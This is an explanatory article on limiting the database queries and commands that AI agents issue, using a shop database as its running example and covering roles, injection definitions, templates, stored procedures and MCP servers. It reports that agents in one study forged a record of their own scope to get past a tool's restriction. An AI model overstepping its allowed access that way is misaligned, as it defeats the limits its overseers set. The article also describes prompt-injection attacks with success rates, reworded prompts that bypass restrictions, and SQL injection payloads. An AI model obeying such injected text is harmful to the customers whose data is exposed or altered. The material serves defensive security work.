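# Restricting the queries and commands that AI agents may send to databases and computer systems

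## Databases, agents and who writes the query

Most organisations keep their records in databases, which software reads or changes by sending written requests called queries. For about fifty years engineers have limited which queries a program or person may send, by fixing the wording in advance, checking each query on arrival, or hiding part of the data from the account that asks. AI agents have reopened the question of how well these limits work. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. When a tool reaches a database or an operating system, the model usually writes the query or command itself, based on the text it has just read.

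### Tables, statements and roles

Most business databases are relational, which means that they store data in tables. PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page in the manual of a widely used open-source database, defines a table as a named collection of rows; every row has the same named columns, and each column holds one type of data. An online shop might keep four of them:

| Table | One row for each | Columns |
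|---|---|---|
| `customers` | customer | id, name, email, address |
| `orders` | order | id, customer_id, order_date, status, amount |
| `tickets` | message to the support desk | id, customer_id, opened, message |
| `staff` | employee | id, name, job, salary |

A database's schema describes its tables, their columns and the rules that values must obey. Rows refer to rows in other tables by number, so a row of `orders` with customer_id 208 belongs to the customer whose id is 208.

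Programs and people send instructions to such a database in SQL, and each complete instruction is called a statement. `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 4417` reads one value from one row. INSERT adds rows, UPDATE changes them, DELETE removes them, and DROP TABLE removes a table along with its contents. A statement as short as `DELETE FROM orders`, which has no WHERE clause to limit it to certain rows, empties the table.

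Every statement runs under a role, a named set of permissions. The shop's administrator could create a `support` role that can read `customers`, `orders` and `tickets` but has no rights on `staff`. A query for salaries under that role returns an error. The database checks only whether the role may access the data, not why someone wants it.

### One question, there and back

Suppose customer 208 opens the shop's chat window and asks where last week's order is. The support agent that answers already has some text from its developer in its context, which is everything the model reads before it produces output: instructions, a description of the schema and a list of tools. In the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside systems, each tool has a name and a formal description of the arguments it accepts. The model responds to the question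 with a tool call, a message made of a tool's name and its arguments:

```
{
  "name": "run_query",
  "arguments": {
    "sql": "SELECT id, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 208 AND order_date >= '2026-11-27'"
  }
}
```

The MCP server, the program that offers the tool, connects to the database under the role `support` and passes on the SQL. The database parses the statement, checks the role's permissions, runs the query and returns one row: order 4417, shipped. The server sends that row back as the tool's result, the result enters the model's context, and the model writes to the customer that order 4417 is on its way. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* divides the same path into four steps: classifying the question, translating it into SQL, running the SQL and summarising the result. The model is involved in every step except running the SQL.

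This path differs from older software in two ways. First, the model generates the arguments, sampling them from a distribution that depends on everything in its context. As Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy*, the user did not choose the arguments directly, no fixed program has vetted them, and nobody could derive them from the user's identity. Second, the rows that the database returns also enter the context, and the message column of `tickets` holds text that strangers wrote.

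The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. It also requires servers to validate inputs, apply access controls and limit the rate of calls. The server's developer decides what those controls contain, and a tool like `run_query`, whose only argument is a string, accepts any SQL as valid input.

### Programmer, analyst, model

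Before agents, a programmer or an analyst wrote queries like the one above. The programmer who builds the shop's order page writes the query once, with a placeholder for the order number, and ships it with the rest of the code. Colleagues can review the query, and it stays the same from day to day. Baig and colleagues explain that security then rests on the assumption that the caller's behaviour follows from its source code, so an attacker who wants a different request has to change the code or steal a credential.

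A trained analyst writes free-form SQL that nobody has reviewed, so protection depends on the analyst. Analysts know that salaries are confidential, notice when a result looks wrong, and can lose their jobs. They also don't treat the words "delete all orders" in a ticket as a command they must carry out.

A model composes SQL as freely as the analyst does, and for people who could not have written the query at all, which is the attraction. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, cite industry figures according to which around two in three people in the global workforce have access to business intelligence tools, while only 21 percent feel confident in working with data. Text-to-SQL, the translation of an ordinary question into a SQL query, is meant to close that gap. They define the task as finding the most probable query Q, given the question q and the schema S:

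$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

A query is correct if its result matches what the question meant, regardless of who asked. If a customer asks what each employee earns, `SELECT name, salary FROM staff` is a correct translation, so a separate check has to determine whether the customer may see the salaries.

Restrictions on queries used to come largely from the programmer, who determined what a page could disclose by choosing which queries to write, whether or not anyone thought of that as an access policy. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), agents have no developer in this position. Instead, a user states the task in ordinary language and may know nothing about security, and the agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the task needs them. Testing only partly makes up for this because, as Baig and colleagues note, n trials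 without a failure put a bound on how often a model goes wrong but don't show that it never will.

### Where bad queries come from and what they do

A hostile customer may ask outright for other people's addresses or tell the agent to disregard its instructions. An attack may also come through the data when the user is innocent, as when someone files a ticket containing a command and the agent reads it while helping a member of staff. Park describes a support agent that sends out phishing emails after reading such a record. Even without an attacker, the model may make a mistake.

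A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model takes as an instruction. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use the term more broadly and distinguish the hostile customer from the hostile ticket by who issued the instruction. A logged-in customer who demands what the developer has forbidden is an authenticated source whose objective conflicts with the system's, and they call this direct prompt injection. The ticket is an unauthenticated source, and its instruction counts as an indirect injection only if the resulting action also fails to serve the user's task. A cooking agent that follows a web recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F is doing its job, even though the instruction comes from an outsider. "Please check order 4417" in a shop's ticket is also an outsider's instruction, and an agent that refused all such requests could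 not do its job.

Honest mistakes are common enough to plan for. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions over 95 real-world databases, the strongest published result that Dave and colleagues report is 81.67 percent, so nearly one question in five still got a query with the wrong result. Usually that only misinforms someone, but an UPDATE with the wrong WHERE clause can change the wrong rows. An agent can also run a query that its permissions allow but its task does not call for. Siu and colleagues imagine a recipe assistant that looks through the user's medical records for dietary restrictions nobody mentioned.

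This classification of harms dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sorted violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. In the shop's database, `SELECT name, salary FROM staff` is an example of disclosure and `DELETE FROM orders` is an example of damage. Queries that exhaust resources are harder to spot because they can look harmless. `SELECT * FROM orders a, orders b` pairs every order with every order. With a million orders, that makes a trillion pairs, which may leave the database little capacity for customers.

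Any of the causes can lead to any of the harms, and the query text may be identical each time. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the security non-profit OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models, therefore covers damaging actions regardless of what made the model malfunction. Practitioners moved that risk from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). But a restriction has to fit the harm. A read-only role prevents the deletion but not the harms involving the salaries or the trillion pairs.

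### The confused deputy

A customer chatting with an agent has no rights in the database, but the agent does, and an attacker who cannot reach the data directly can try to use the agent's rights. The standard account of this problem is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler wrote debugging output to any file the user named. It also collected usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there, and the same directory held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

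Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use. He considers several checks on file names, but they either block legitimate output or miss some other sensitive file. He prefers a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would then use the user's capability for the user's output and its own for the statistics.

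An agent whose role has broad permissions is in the same position as the compiler. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries". The user isn't allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, because of its administrative duties, so it runs the query. Common software does little to prevent this by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three toolkits for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three control which tools an agent has, but unless the developer adds a check, none reliably verifies that the rules allow a particular call with particular values. Checking an argument's type isn't enough, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a legitimate one.

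Hardy's compiler behaved the same way every time. Baig and colleagues call a model in this role a "stochastic deputy", which has more authority than the request needs, may choose differently on identical inputs, and receives instructions and data through a single channel. The single channel weakens Hardy's remedy. A compiler can keep the user's file separate from its own because a programmer wrote separate code for each, but a model with two capabilities still has to choose between them, and the text of a ticket can influence its choice.

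OWASP recommends running each action with the permissions of the user who asked for it. This removes the extra permissions that a hostile customer could exploit, but it helps less against hidden instructions. If the shop's manager, who is allowed to see salaries, asks the agent to go through the new tickets, a command hidden in one of them can run with the manager's permissions, and every permission check will pass.

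### Expressiveness and authority

A smaller language is not necessarily safer. A language's expressiveness is the set of distinct questions or operations that an agent can write in it. An agent's authority is the set of effects and disclosures that it can bring about through an interface. A language whose only command, WIPE, deletes every table is barely expressive, but it gives an agent the authority to destroy the whole database. An agent could instead have unrestricted read-only SQL on a separate copy of the shop's data that contains only order dates and statuses. It could write endless different queries, but the most harm it could do is tie up the copy or reveal those dates and statuses.

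Write L for the set of queries, and sequences of queries, that an interface accepts, and E(q) for what q changes or discloses under the agent's role. Expressiveness is a property of L. Authority is the union of the effects:

$$A = \bigcup_{q \in L} E(q)$$

Removing a query from L therefore leaves A unchanged if something still in L has the same effect. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) found this in practice in *AuthorityLens*, when they measured the authority of coding agents by the outcomes they could reach. One agent's planning mode blocked the ordinary file editor but kept the command line, so the agent could still do everything that its building mode allowed.

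*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, uses "permission" for what a program may do to an object directly and "authority" for a wider category that also covers what it can cause through others. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read it without the permission. A customer who can't query a database directly has the same kind of authority if a chat agent will run the query and pass on the results.

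Reducing a program's authority need not change the job it does. The Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to a copying program, which must be able to open any file the user might have named. `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` produces the same copy, but the shell opens both files first, so the program needs access to nothing else. Tools for agents can follow either pattern. `get_orders(customer_id)` must be able to fetch any customer's orders, and a manipulated model can supply any ID. `get_orders()` takes the customer's identity from the login, so it can fetch only that customer's orders, which are the only ones the customer should see.

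Baig and colleagues tested a version of this on a system with many tenants (client organisations that share one service). Their tool took a tenant's number as an argument and correctly checked that the caller was entitled to access that tenant. It still served all 26 out-of-scope requests the models attempted, because the caller was entitled to access more tenants than the task covered. Once the argument was removed, agents could no longer make an out-of-scope request through the tool. In 12 of 56 trials, however, they got around the interface by forging a record of their own scope, which they were able to overwrite.

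### Five places for a rule

The shop's rule that the support agent must not read salaries can stand in any of five places.

| Place | Form of the rule |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer's instruction "never query the staff table" |
| Decoding | Software blocks the word `staff` while the model generates the query |
| Tool | The agent gets `get_order_status` and no tool that accepts SQL |
| Validator | A program between agent and database parses each query and refuses any that names a table off its list |
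| Database | The role `support` has no rights on `staff` |

Only a restriction in the prompt relies on the model's compliance. As Baig and colleagues put it, the developer's sentence in the prompt competes with an attacker's on equal terms. The other four can hold even if an attacker has complete influence over the model, as long as the agent has no other route to the data. Baig and colleagues recommend the lowest layer that a deployment permits. They object to filters inside individual tools because programmers forget them. With n tools and m tables, there are up to n × m places to omit a filter, and an omission raises no error.

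Siu and colleagues argue that the same query can be a routine stock check or a breach, depending on who started it and why. Much of this information is in the model's context, but the database receives only a role and a statement. A rule such as "Look up an address only if the ticket concerns a delivery" takes one line in a prompt but is awkward to express as a database permission.

Some teams cannot enforce restrictions in the database, because changing one that is in production needs approval they may not get. Baig and colleagues describe a fallback for these teams, in which all queries must pass through a single module in the application. This is weaker because an agent that finds a way around the module can read every tenant's rows, while one that tries to get around permissions in the database receives an error.

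## Parameterized queries and the definition of injection

Placeholders, like the one for the order number in the shop's order-page query, are the standard defence against SQL injection. In this attack, text that a program handles as data becomes part of a command. Whether placeholders also protect a database from an agent depends on how much of the query the agent writes.

### The login query

The textbook case is a login form. In the version that Su and Wassermann give in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), the program builds its query by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor typed:

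```
"SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='" + name + "' AND password='" + password + "'"
```

A visitor who types a correct name and password gets a row back, and the program logs them in. Suppose a visitor enters `badguy` as the name and `' OR 'a'='a` as the password. The database then receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='badguy' AND password='' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark at the start of the input ends the password string, and the database reads what follows as SQL. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and the visitor logs in without the password.

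Doubling every quotation mark in the input makes the database treat each one as an ordinary character, which would stop this attack but not every injection attack. Su and Wassermann also show a page that looks up a customer's stored credit cards by a numeric card type. The query has no quotation marks around the number, so an attacker who enters `2 OR 1=1` gets every card number in the table.

A prepared statement avoids the problem by keeping the input out of the query text. The program sends the database a template, which is a query with marked places for values:

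```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = $1 AND password = $2
```

The database works out the template's structure before it receives any input. The program then sends the two values separately, and the database compares each one with its column. If the attacker's string arrives as `$2`, the database looks for an account with that string as its password and finds none. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led developers to better defaults.

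In a parameterized query, a placeholder can stand only for a value, not for a table, column or keyword.

### What counts as an injection

Su and Wassermann knew of no earlier formal definition of SQL injection, which meant that researchers could judge defences only by examples and informal argument. Their definition models a program as a set of constant strings and a set of filters. A filter is any function that turns one string into another, such as one that doubles quotation marks. The program builds a query q by joining pieces:

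$$q = q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_\ell, \qquad q_j = s \ \text{ or } \ q_j = f(i)$$

Here s is a constant string, i is an input and f is a filter. A parser then arranges q into a parse tree. The root of the tree is the whole statement, the leaves are its words and symbols, and each node in between has a grammatical label such as "condition" or "number". The developer chooses a set U of grammar symbols that inputs may take. An input has a permitted form if some node whose label is in U covers exactly that input and nothing else. The query is an injection attack if two conditions hold:

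- q has a valid parse tree, so that the database would run it;
- at least one filtered input in q does not have a permitted form in that tree.

In the credit card query, which ends in `cardtype=2`, a node labelled "number" covers the input `2` exactly. If the input is `2 OR 1=1`, the parser groups the `2` with `cardtype=` as one condition and treats `1=1` as another. No node covers exactly this input, so the query is an attack whatever U contains.

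If U contains only literals, meaning numbers and quoted text, inputs are restricted roughly as they are in a prepared statement. Su and Wassermann left U adjustable because some programs need to accept more than literals. The bug tracker Bugzilla, for instance, can store the conditional part of a search for later use, so a whole condition is a legitimate input there.

Su and Wassermann's checker, SQLCHECK, sits between the program and the database. The program puts a pair of markers, random four-letter strings, around each input. SQLCHECK then tries to parse the marked query with an extended SQL grammar that allows a marked passage only where a symbol in U can stand. If parsing succeeds, it strips the markers and passes the query on. Su and Wassermann prove that SQLCHECK passes a query exactly when the query is grammatical and is not an attack under their definition.

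Su and Wassermann tested SQLCHECK on five web applications, each in two programming languages, using attacks that another research group had compiled from security advisories and similar sources. In each language, SQLCHECK blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about 3 milliseconds per query. Given the proof, the perfect score mostly confirms that the code matches the theory. Nobody had designed the attacks to get past SQLCHECK, and Su and Wassermann concede that an attacker could defeat their implementation by trying marker strings until one worked.

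In *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), Ray and Ligatti argue that changes to the parse tree are the wrong test. If a program inserts an input after `WHERE pin=`, an attacker can enter `exit()`, a function call. One node covers the call exactly, so SQLCHECK can accept it, although the attacker has made the database run code. SQLCHECK can also accept the comparison `1000>GLOBAL`, which an attacker can repeat with different numbers to narrow down the value of a hidden variable. It raises a false alarm when a program joins a file name and an extension with a dot inside one pair of quotation marks, because neither input fills the quoted text by itself. Developers could leave function calls and comparisons out of U, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that they would know which symbols to exclude.

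Their own definition uses closed values, which are fully evaluated terms with no variables, such as 42 or 'Paris'. An injection occurs when any symbol from an untrusted input ends up outside a closed value. Under this definition, the function call is an attack and the file name isn't. The two definitions agree on prepared statements, because whatever arrives through a placeholder is both a literal and a closed value, but they disagree about programs that join strings.

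### When the agent writes the whole query

Both definitions apply only to queries in which the programmer wrote some of the text. Su and Wassermann explicitly assume that the constant strings represent what the programmer intended, so a query that drops a needed table doesn't count as an injection if the programmer wrote it by mistake. They defend this assumption as practical because programmers rarely write formal specifications and the code is the best record of what a query should do.

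The shop's `run_query` tool, which accepts any SQL, has no such record. The developer wrote no part of the query, so it consists of a single piece, q = f(i), where i is the string in the agent's tool call and f leaves it unchanged. The input therefore covers the whole tree. If U contains the symbol for a complete statement, every grammatical query has a permitted form, so even `DELETE FROM orders` is not an attack. If U contains no symbol that can cover a complete statement, every query is an attack, including the one that found order 4417.

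If a grammar has a separate symbol for each type of statement, the developer could include SELECT statements in U and leave out DELETE statements. U would then be just an allowlist of statement types, and the check would give the same result if the programmer had written the query.

Counting the customer's question as the input and the model as a filter doesn't help. The definition allows any function from strings to strings as a filter, but this filter's output is again the entire query. SQLCHECK's markers also stop working, because they have to pass through the filter with the input. When a model reads "where is my order?" and writes a SELECT statement, it doesn't copy any passage that a marker could surround. Ray and Ligatti's definition has no adjustable U and gives a single answer. If the agent's text is untrusted, every query it writes is an injection, because the word SELECT is not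 a value.

### Templates with values from the agent

The definition becomes useful again when a developer writes the template and the agent supplies only values. MCP Toolbox, Google's MCP server for databases, supports this arrangement, but one of its ready-made tools, `postgres-execute-sql`, runs any SQL the agent writes. The documentation page *Tools* recommends such tools only while a developer is involved, for example during prototyping, and calls letting a model run arbitrary queries in production "highly dangerous".

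For production, Google recommends custom tools. One for the shop could look like this:

```
kind: tools
name: get_order_status
type: postgres-sql
source: shop-db
statement: |
  SELECT id, status FROM orders WHERE id = $1
description: Look up the status of one order.
parameters:
  - name: order_id
    type: integer
    description: The order number
```

The agent's tool call now contains a name and a number, and Toolbox passes the number to PostgreSQL as the value of a prepared statement. The developer can also restrict the values to a list, a pattern or a range. Even an attacker who fully controls the model can use this tool only to look up the status of orders, one at a time. But the agent can't find out how much a customer spent last year until somebody writes a tool for that question.

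Developers sometimes want one tool to cover several tables or columns. Placeholders can't do this, so Toolbox also has template parameters. In Google's example, `SELECT {{array .columnNames}} FROM {{.tableName}}`, the agent chooses both the columns and the table. Toolbox inserts these values into the query text before the database prepares the statement, so the program is joining strings again. Google warns that template parameters are "prone to SQL injections".

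Google suggests two mitigations. The `escape` setting puts delimiters around a value so that the database reads it as a name, and the `allowedValues` setting rejects any value that isn't on the developer's list. Escaping alone would not protect the shop's salaries if the tool ran under a role that can read every table, because `staff` is a valid table name. In Su and Wassermann's terms, U contains names, and `staff` is a name. A list containing only `orders` and `tickets` would keep the agent out of the `staff` table.

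### A valid number for someone else's order

Suppose customer 208 asks about order 4418, which belongs to customer 209. The agent calls `get_order_status` with the number 4418, the database runs exactly the query the developer wrote, and customer 208 learns the status of customer 209's order. The number is a literal and a closed value, so this is not an injection under either definition.

Web developers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a case in a public chatbot. The chatbot took an order ID from the conversation and passed it to a lookup function that never checked who was asking. The IDs consisted of a fixed prefix and six digits, so an attacker could enumerate them. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details, sometimes for several orders at once.

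As with `get_orders()`, the remedy is to take the customer's identity from the login. The shop's developer can add `AND customer_id = $2` to the template and declare `customer_id` an authenticated parameter. Toolbox then fills it from the ID token, a record of the login that the application attaches to the request, rather than from the tool call. The model can still submit order number 4418, but the database returns no rows if customer 208 is logged in.

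Google's *Core*, the documentation of a library that connects applications to Toolbox, describes an alternative called parameter binding. The application fixes a value before it gives the tool to the model, so the model is not asked for the value and cannot change it. Binding needs no change to the tool's configuration on the server, so the server still treats the value as an ordinary argument. An agent with another route to the server, such as a command line, could call the tool directly with another customer's number. An authenticated parameter would prevent this unless the agent could also obtain the other customer's token.

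Other documentation gives similar advice. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* warns that letting a model control the user ID may be a security risk and recommends that application logic set the ID instead. Google Cloud's *Use parameterized views in agentic applications* also covers tenant IDs, which the application, rather than the model, supplies to the query.

Binding a login works well when the login determines whose data the task concerns. A support worker's login doesn't, because support staff may open any customer's orders. The application could instead bind the customer number from the open ticket. While the agent works on a ticket from customer 208, it could then read only that customer's orders, even if the ticket contains a hidden instruction to look up someone else's.

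Templates don't stop a model from following a hidden instruction. A web form can save a hostile ticket with a prepared INSERT statement, and the database will store every word as data, but the model may still follow those words when it reads the ticket. David C argues that a model has no counterpart to the parameterized query, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. On this view, prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and developers should focus on limits outside the model.

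### Experiments with free-form SQL

In 2023 Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested what happens when the model is the only safeguard. They built a small job-listings website with a chatbot based on LangChain and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The chatbot wrote free-form SQL under a role that could read and change every table. They tried one version that ran a single query per question and another that could run several. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, the published version of the study, ran each attack 20 times:

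| Attack | Where the attacker's text was | Prompt | Success, one query | Success, several queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat | Default | 100% | 100% |
| Change records | Chat | Default | 100% | 100% |
| Copy out a table | Chat | Default | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table | Chat | Forbids writes | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data | Chat | Forbids this | 100% | 100% |
| Falsify answers to other users | Job listing | Restricted | 100% | 60% |
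| Replace another user's email address | Job listing | Restricted | Not applicable | 100% |

With the default prompt, the chatbot wrote whatever query the user requested, so the attacker needed no special wording. The restricted prompts stopped some simple attempts, and Pedro and colleagues had to reword their requests to get past the restrictions. The last attack in the table needs two queries, one to make the change and one to answer the innocent user's question so that nothing looks wrong. An attacker could then use the new address to take over the account through password recovery.

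Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on seven models. Two of these, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run the version with several queries. Every attack worked on the other five (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna), although in the email attack PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then revealed the attack in the answer or got stuck in a loop. The attacks on GPT-4 needed the most elaborate prompts. In 2023 the researchers had failed to reproduce the email attack on it, but they succeeded in the published version of the paper.

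The published study also covers five existing open-source applications. Two security analysts had up to three hours with each, and their attacks worked in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. The code of one application, Dataherald, blocked queries that write to the database, so attacks that depended on writing did not apply to it. Pedro and colleagues also trained a small model to generate attack prompts, which succeeded in 11 of the 23 combinations.

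Most of the applications behind these figures had no defence except the prompt. In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) cite several recorded vulnerabilities in frameworks that ran model-written SQL with little filtering. They say public reports of companies losing customer databases this way are still rare, and attribute this to limited disclosure and the novelty of such systems.

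The 2023 version matched four defences to the attacks. A read-only role stopped every attack that wrote to the database. Rewriting each query to cover only the current user's rows stopped the chatbot from reading other users' data, as did loading the current user's data into the prompt in advance. A second model that inspected query results for hidden instructions caught both attacks made through job listings, but Pedro and colleagues consider it a partial measure because an attacker may be able to fool it too. It was also the slowest defence, adding about 0.4 seconds per question, compared with under 2 milliseconds for rewriting a query.

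In the published version, Pedro and colleagues explain why they did not use existing tools against SQL injection. The model can write a complete statement with no template to fill in, so those tools have nothing to flag. Su and Wassermann's definition has the same gap when applied to `run_query`.

### Newer models

The 2023 success rates say little about current models. When Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on newer models, they had no success, though they did not try to improve the prompts. Their main experiment, in April 2026, did not involve SQL. They built TicketOracle, a concert website whose chatbot has one tool, which fetches any web address that the model supplies. The tool runs on the website's own server, so it can reach administrative pages that outsiders can't. Four attacks came through the chat, and the website's prompt did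 not restrict addresses. A fifth came from an instruction in a concert review, this time against a prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse others. The table gives successes in ten trials:

| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Delete data | Change with no visible reply | Planted review, restricted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
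| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The restricted prompt also blocked all four chat attacks on every model. Llama failed against the planted review six times in ten under the unrestricted prompt and ten times in ten under the restricted one. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the restriction made the attack more effective on that model. But they had also rewritten the review to get around the restriction, and the new wording may explain the increase.

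The ten trials were not independent, because they all took place in one conversation. Claude's refusals became shorter as the request was repeated. Even ten independent trials without a success would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Like `run_query`, TicketOracle's tool is weak because it takes a single string argument that can hold anything. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an event identifier and that the application insert it into a template for the web address. For databases, they consider prepared statements necessary wherever a user's values enter a query, but insufficient when the model writes the query's structure. In that case, they recommend a read-only role, a list of permitted tables and columns, and a validator that examines the parse tree and rejects destructive operations.

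## Stored procedures and fixed sets of operations

A template tool such as `get_order_status` runs in a program outside the database, and the role it uses must have permission to read `orders`. An agent that finds another way to connect under that role can read the whole table. Stored procedures avoid this. A stored procedure is a named SQL routine that the database keeps and runs when a program calls it with arguments. The administrator typically lets a role execute certain procedures but gives it no rights on the tables they use. An agent using that role can then do only what those procedures do, however it connects.

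### A refund procedure

Suppose the shop wants its support agent to refund orders of up to €100 from the last 30 days. Permission to update `orders` would be far too broad, because the agent could then change any order's amount, date or owner. In PostgreSQL, the developer could write this instead:

```
CREATE PROCEDURE refund_order(p_order integer, p_ticket integer)
LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER
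SET search_path = shop, pg_temp
AS $$
BEGIN
  UPDATE orders o
  SET status = 'refunded'
  FROM tickets t
  WHERE o.id = p_order
    AND t.id = p_ticket
    AND t.customer_id = o.customer_id
    AND o.status = 'delivered'
    AND o.order_date >= current_date - 30
    AND o.amount <= 100;
  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'Refund not allowed';
  END IF;
END;
$$;
```

The UPDATE marks the order as refunded only if it belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, has arrived, is at most 30 days old and cost no more than €100. The shop's payment program then returns the money. If two calls for the same order arrive together, PostgreSQL makes the second one wait and then checks the status again, so the shop doesn't pay twice.

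The administrator then sets the permissions:

```
REVOKE ALL ON orders, tickets FROM support;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE refund_order FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE refund_order TO support;
```

The second line matters because PostgreSQL lets every role execute a new procedure by default. The agent will need a procedure for each kind of lookup, since it can no longer read the tables directly.

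These checks hold even if an attacker completely controls the model. The application should still bind the ticket number, because otherwise a manipulated agent could pair another customer's order with one of that customer's tickets. The procedure also cannot check whether a refund is deserved. A customer with ten recent orders of €90 could persuade the agent to refund all of them, unless the developer adds a limit per customer.

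### Whose permissions apply

A procedure can run with the permissions of its caller or of its definer, the role that owns it. PostgreSQL uses the caller's permissions unless the developer writes `SECURITY DEFINER`. `refund_order` would fail with the caller's permissions, because `support` has no right to change orders. If the administrator granted that right, the agent could skip the procedure and change orders directly. The classic arrangement therefore requires the procedure to run with its definer's permissions.

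Like Hardy's compiler, a procedure with definer's rights has permissions that its caller lacks. If the database administrator owns the procedure, a mistake in it could affect any table. A safer owner is a role whose only permissions are to read `tickets` and to read and update `orders`. Without the `SET` line, a caller could create a temporary table named `tickets` that links a ticket to the wrong customer, and PostgreSQL would read that table instead of the real one.

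A procedure loses much of its benefit if it builds SQL from its arguments. Suppose the developer gets tired of writing one procedure per search and creates `find_orders`, which takes a condition as text and joins it to `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE`. The condition `id = 4417` works as intended. An attacker could have the agent send this one:

```
false UNION ALL SELECT id, id, current_date, name, salary FROM staff
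```

The result lists every employee's name in the `status` column and salary in the `amount` column. The flaw is the same as in the login form, but the consequences can be worse because the injected SQL runs with the owner's permissions. If the owner can read `staff`, the agent gets data it could not have read by sending free-form SQL under the role `support`.

Microsoft's SQL Server has a safer default. If a procedure and a table have the same owner, SQL Server doesn't check the caller's rights on the table, but it does check them for SQL that the procedure builds as text. The query for salaries would fail there, but so would a legitimate search. The developer may be tempted to fix the search by granting the caller rights on the tables. A better fix on either system is to keep the SQL inside the procedure fixed and pass the arguments to it as parameters.

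### Queries registered in advance

Many apps reach their data through a web interface instead of connecting directly to the database. GraphQL is a query language for such interfaces. A client lists the fields it needs and can follow links between objects, for instance from an order to its customer, then to that customer's other orders. A client can therefore request combinations of data that the server's developers never considered.

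GraphQL's documentation describes a restriction called trusted documents for interfaces that serve only an organisation's own apps. While developers build the app, a program extracts each query from the code, computes its hash (a short fingerprint of the text) and adds the query to the server's allowlist. In production, the app sends the hash and any values the query needs. The server uses the hash to look up the query and, according to GraphQL's *Trusted documents (allowlist)*, should reject any request whose hash is missing or unknown.

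The protection depends on who can register a query. If an agent could register one at runtime, it could write any query and then call it by its hash. Developers must also register sensible queries, so GraphQL's *Trusted documents* recommends code review and automated checks. A registered query that fetches an order by number would still show a customer someone else's order if the server didn't check whether that customer was allowed to see it.

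An agent restricted to trusted documents chooses from a list of prewritten GraphQL queries instead of writing its own. Stored procedures restrict an agent in the same way.

### Seven tools in place of SQL

In April 2026 Microsoft presented an approach with more flexibility than a list of finished queries. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes an MCP server built into Data API builder, an open-source program that puts web interfaces in front of databases. A developer declares which tables, views and stored procedures agents may reach. Microsoft calls each of these an entity. However many entities there are, the server offers the same seven tools, whose arguments Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server* sets out:

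| Tool | Operation | Main arguments |
|---|---|---|
| `describe_entities` | List entities, fields and permitted operations | Entity names (optional) |
| `read_records` | Read rows | Entity, fields, filter, order, number of rows |
| `aggregate_records` | Count, sum, average, minimum or maximum | Entity, function, field, filter, grouping |
| `create_record` | Add a row | Entity, values |
| `update_record` | Change one row | Entity, key, new values |
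| `delete_record` | Remove one row | Entity, key |
| `execute_entity` | Run a stored procedure | Entity, parameters |

The developer sets permissions by role, down to individual fields. With the following entry, the role `support` can read four columns of `orders` but not the amounts:

```
"Orders": {
  "source": "dbo.orders",
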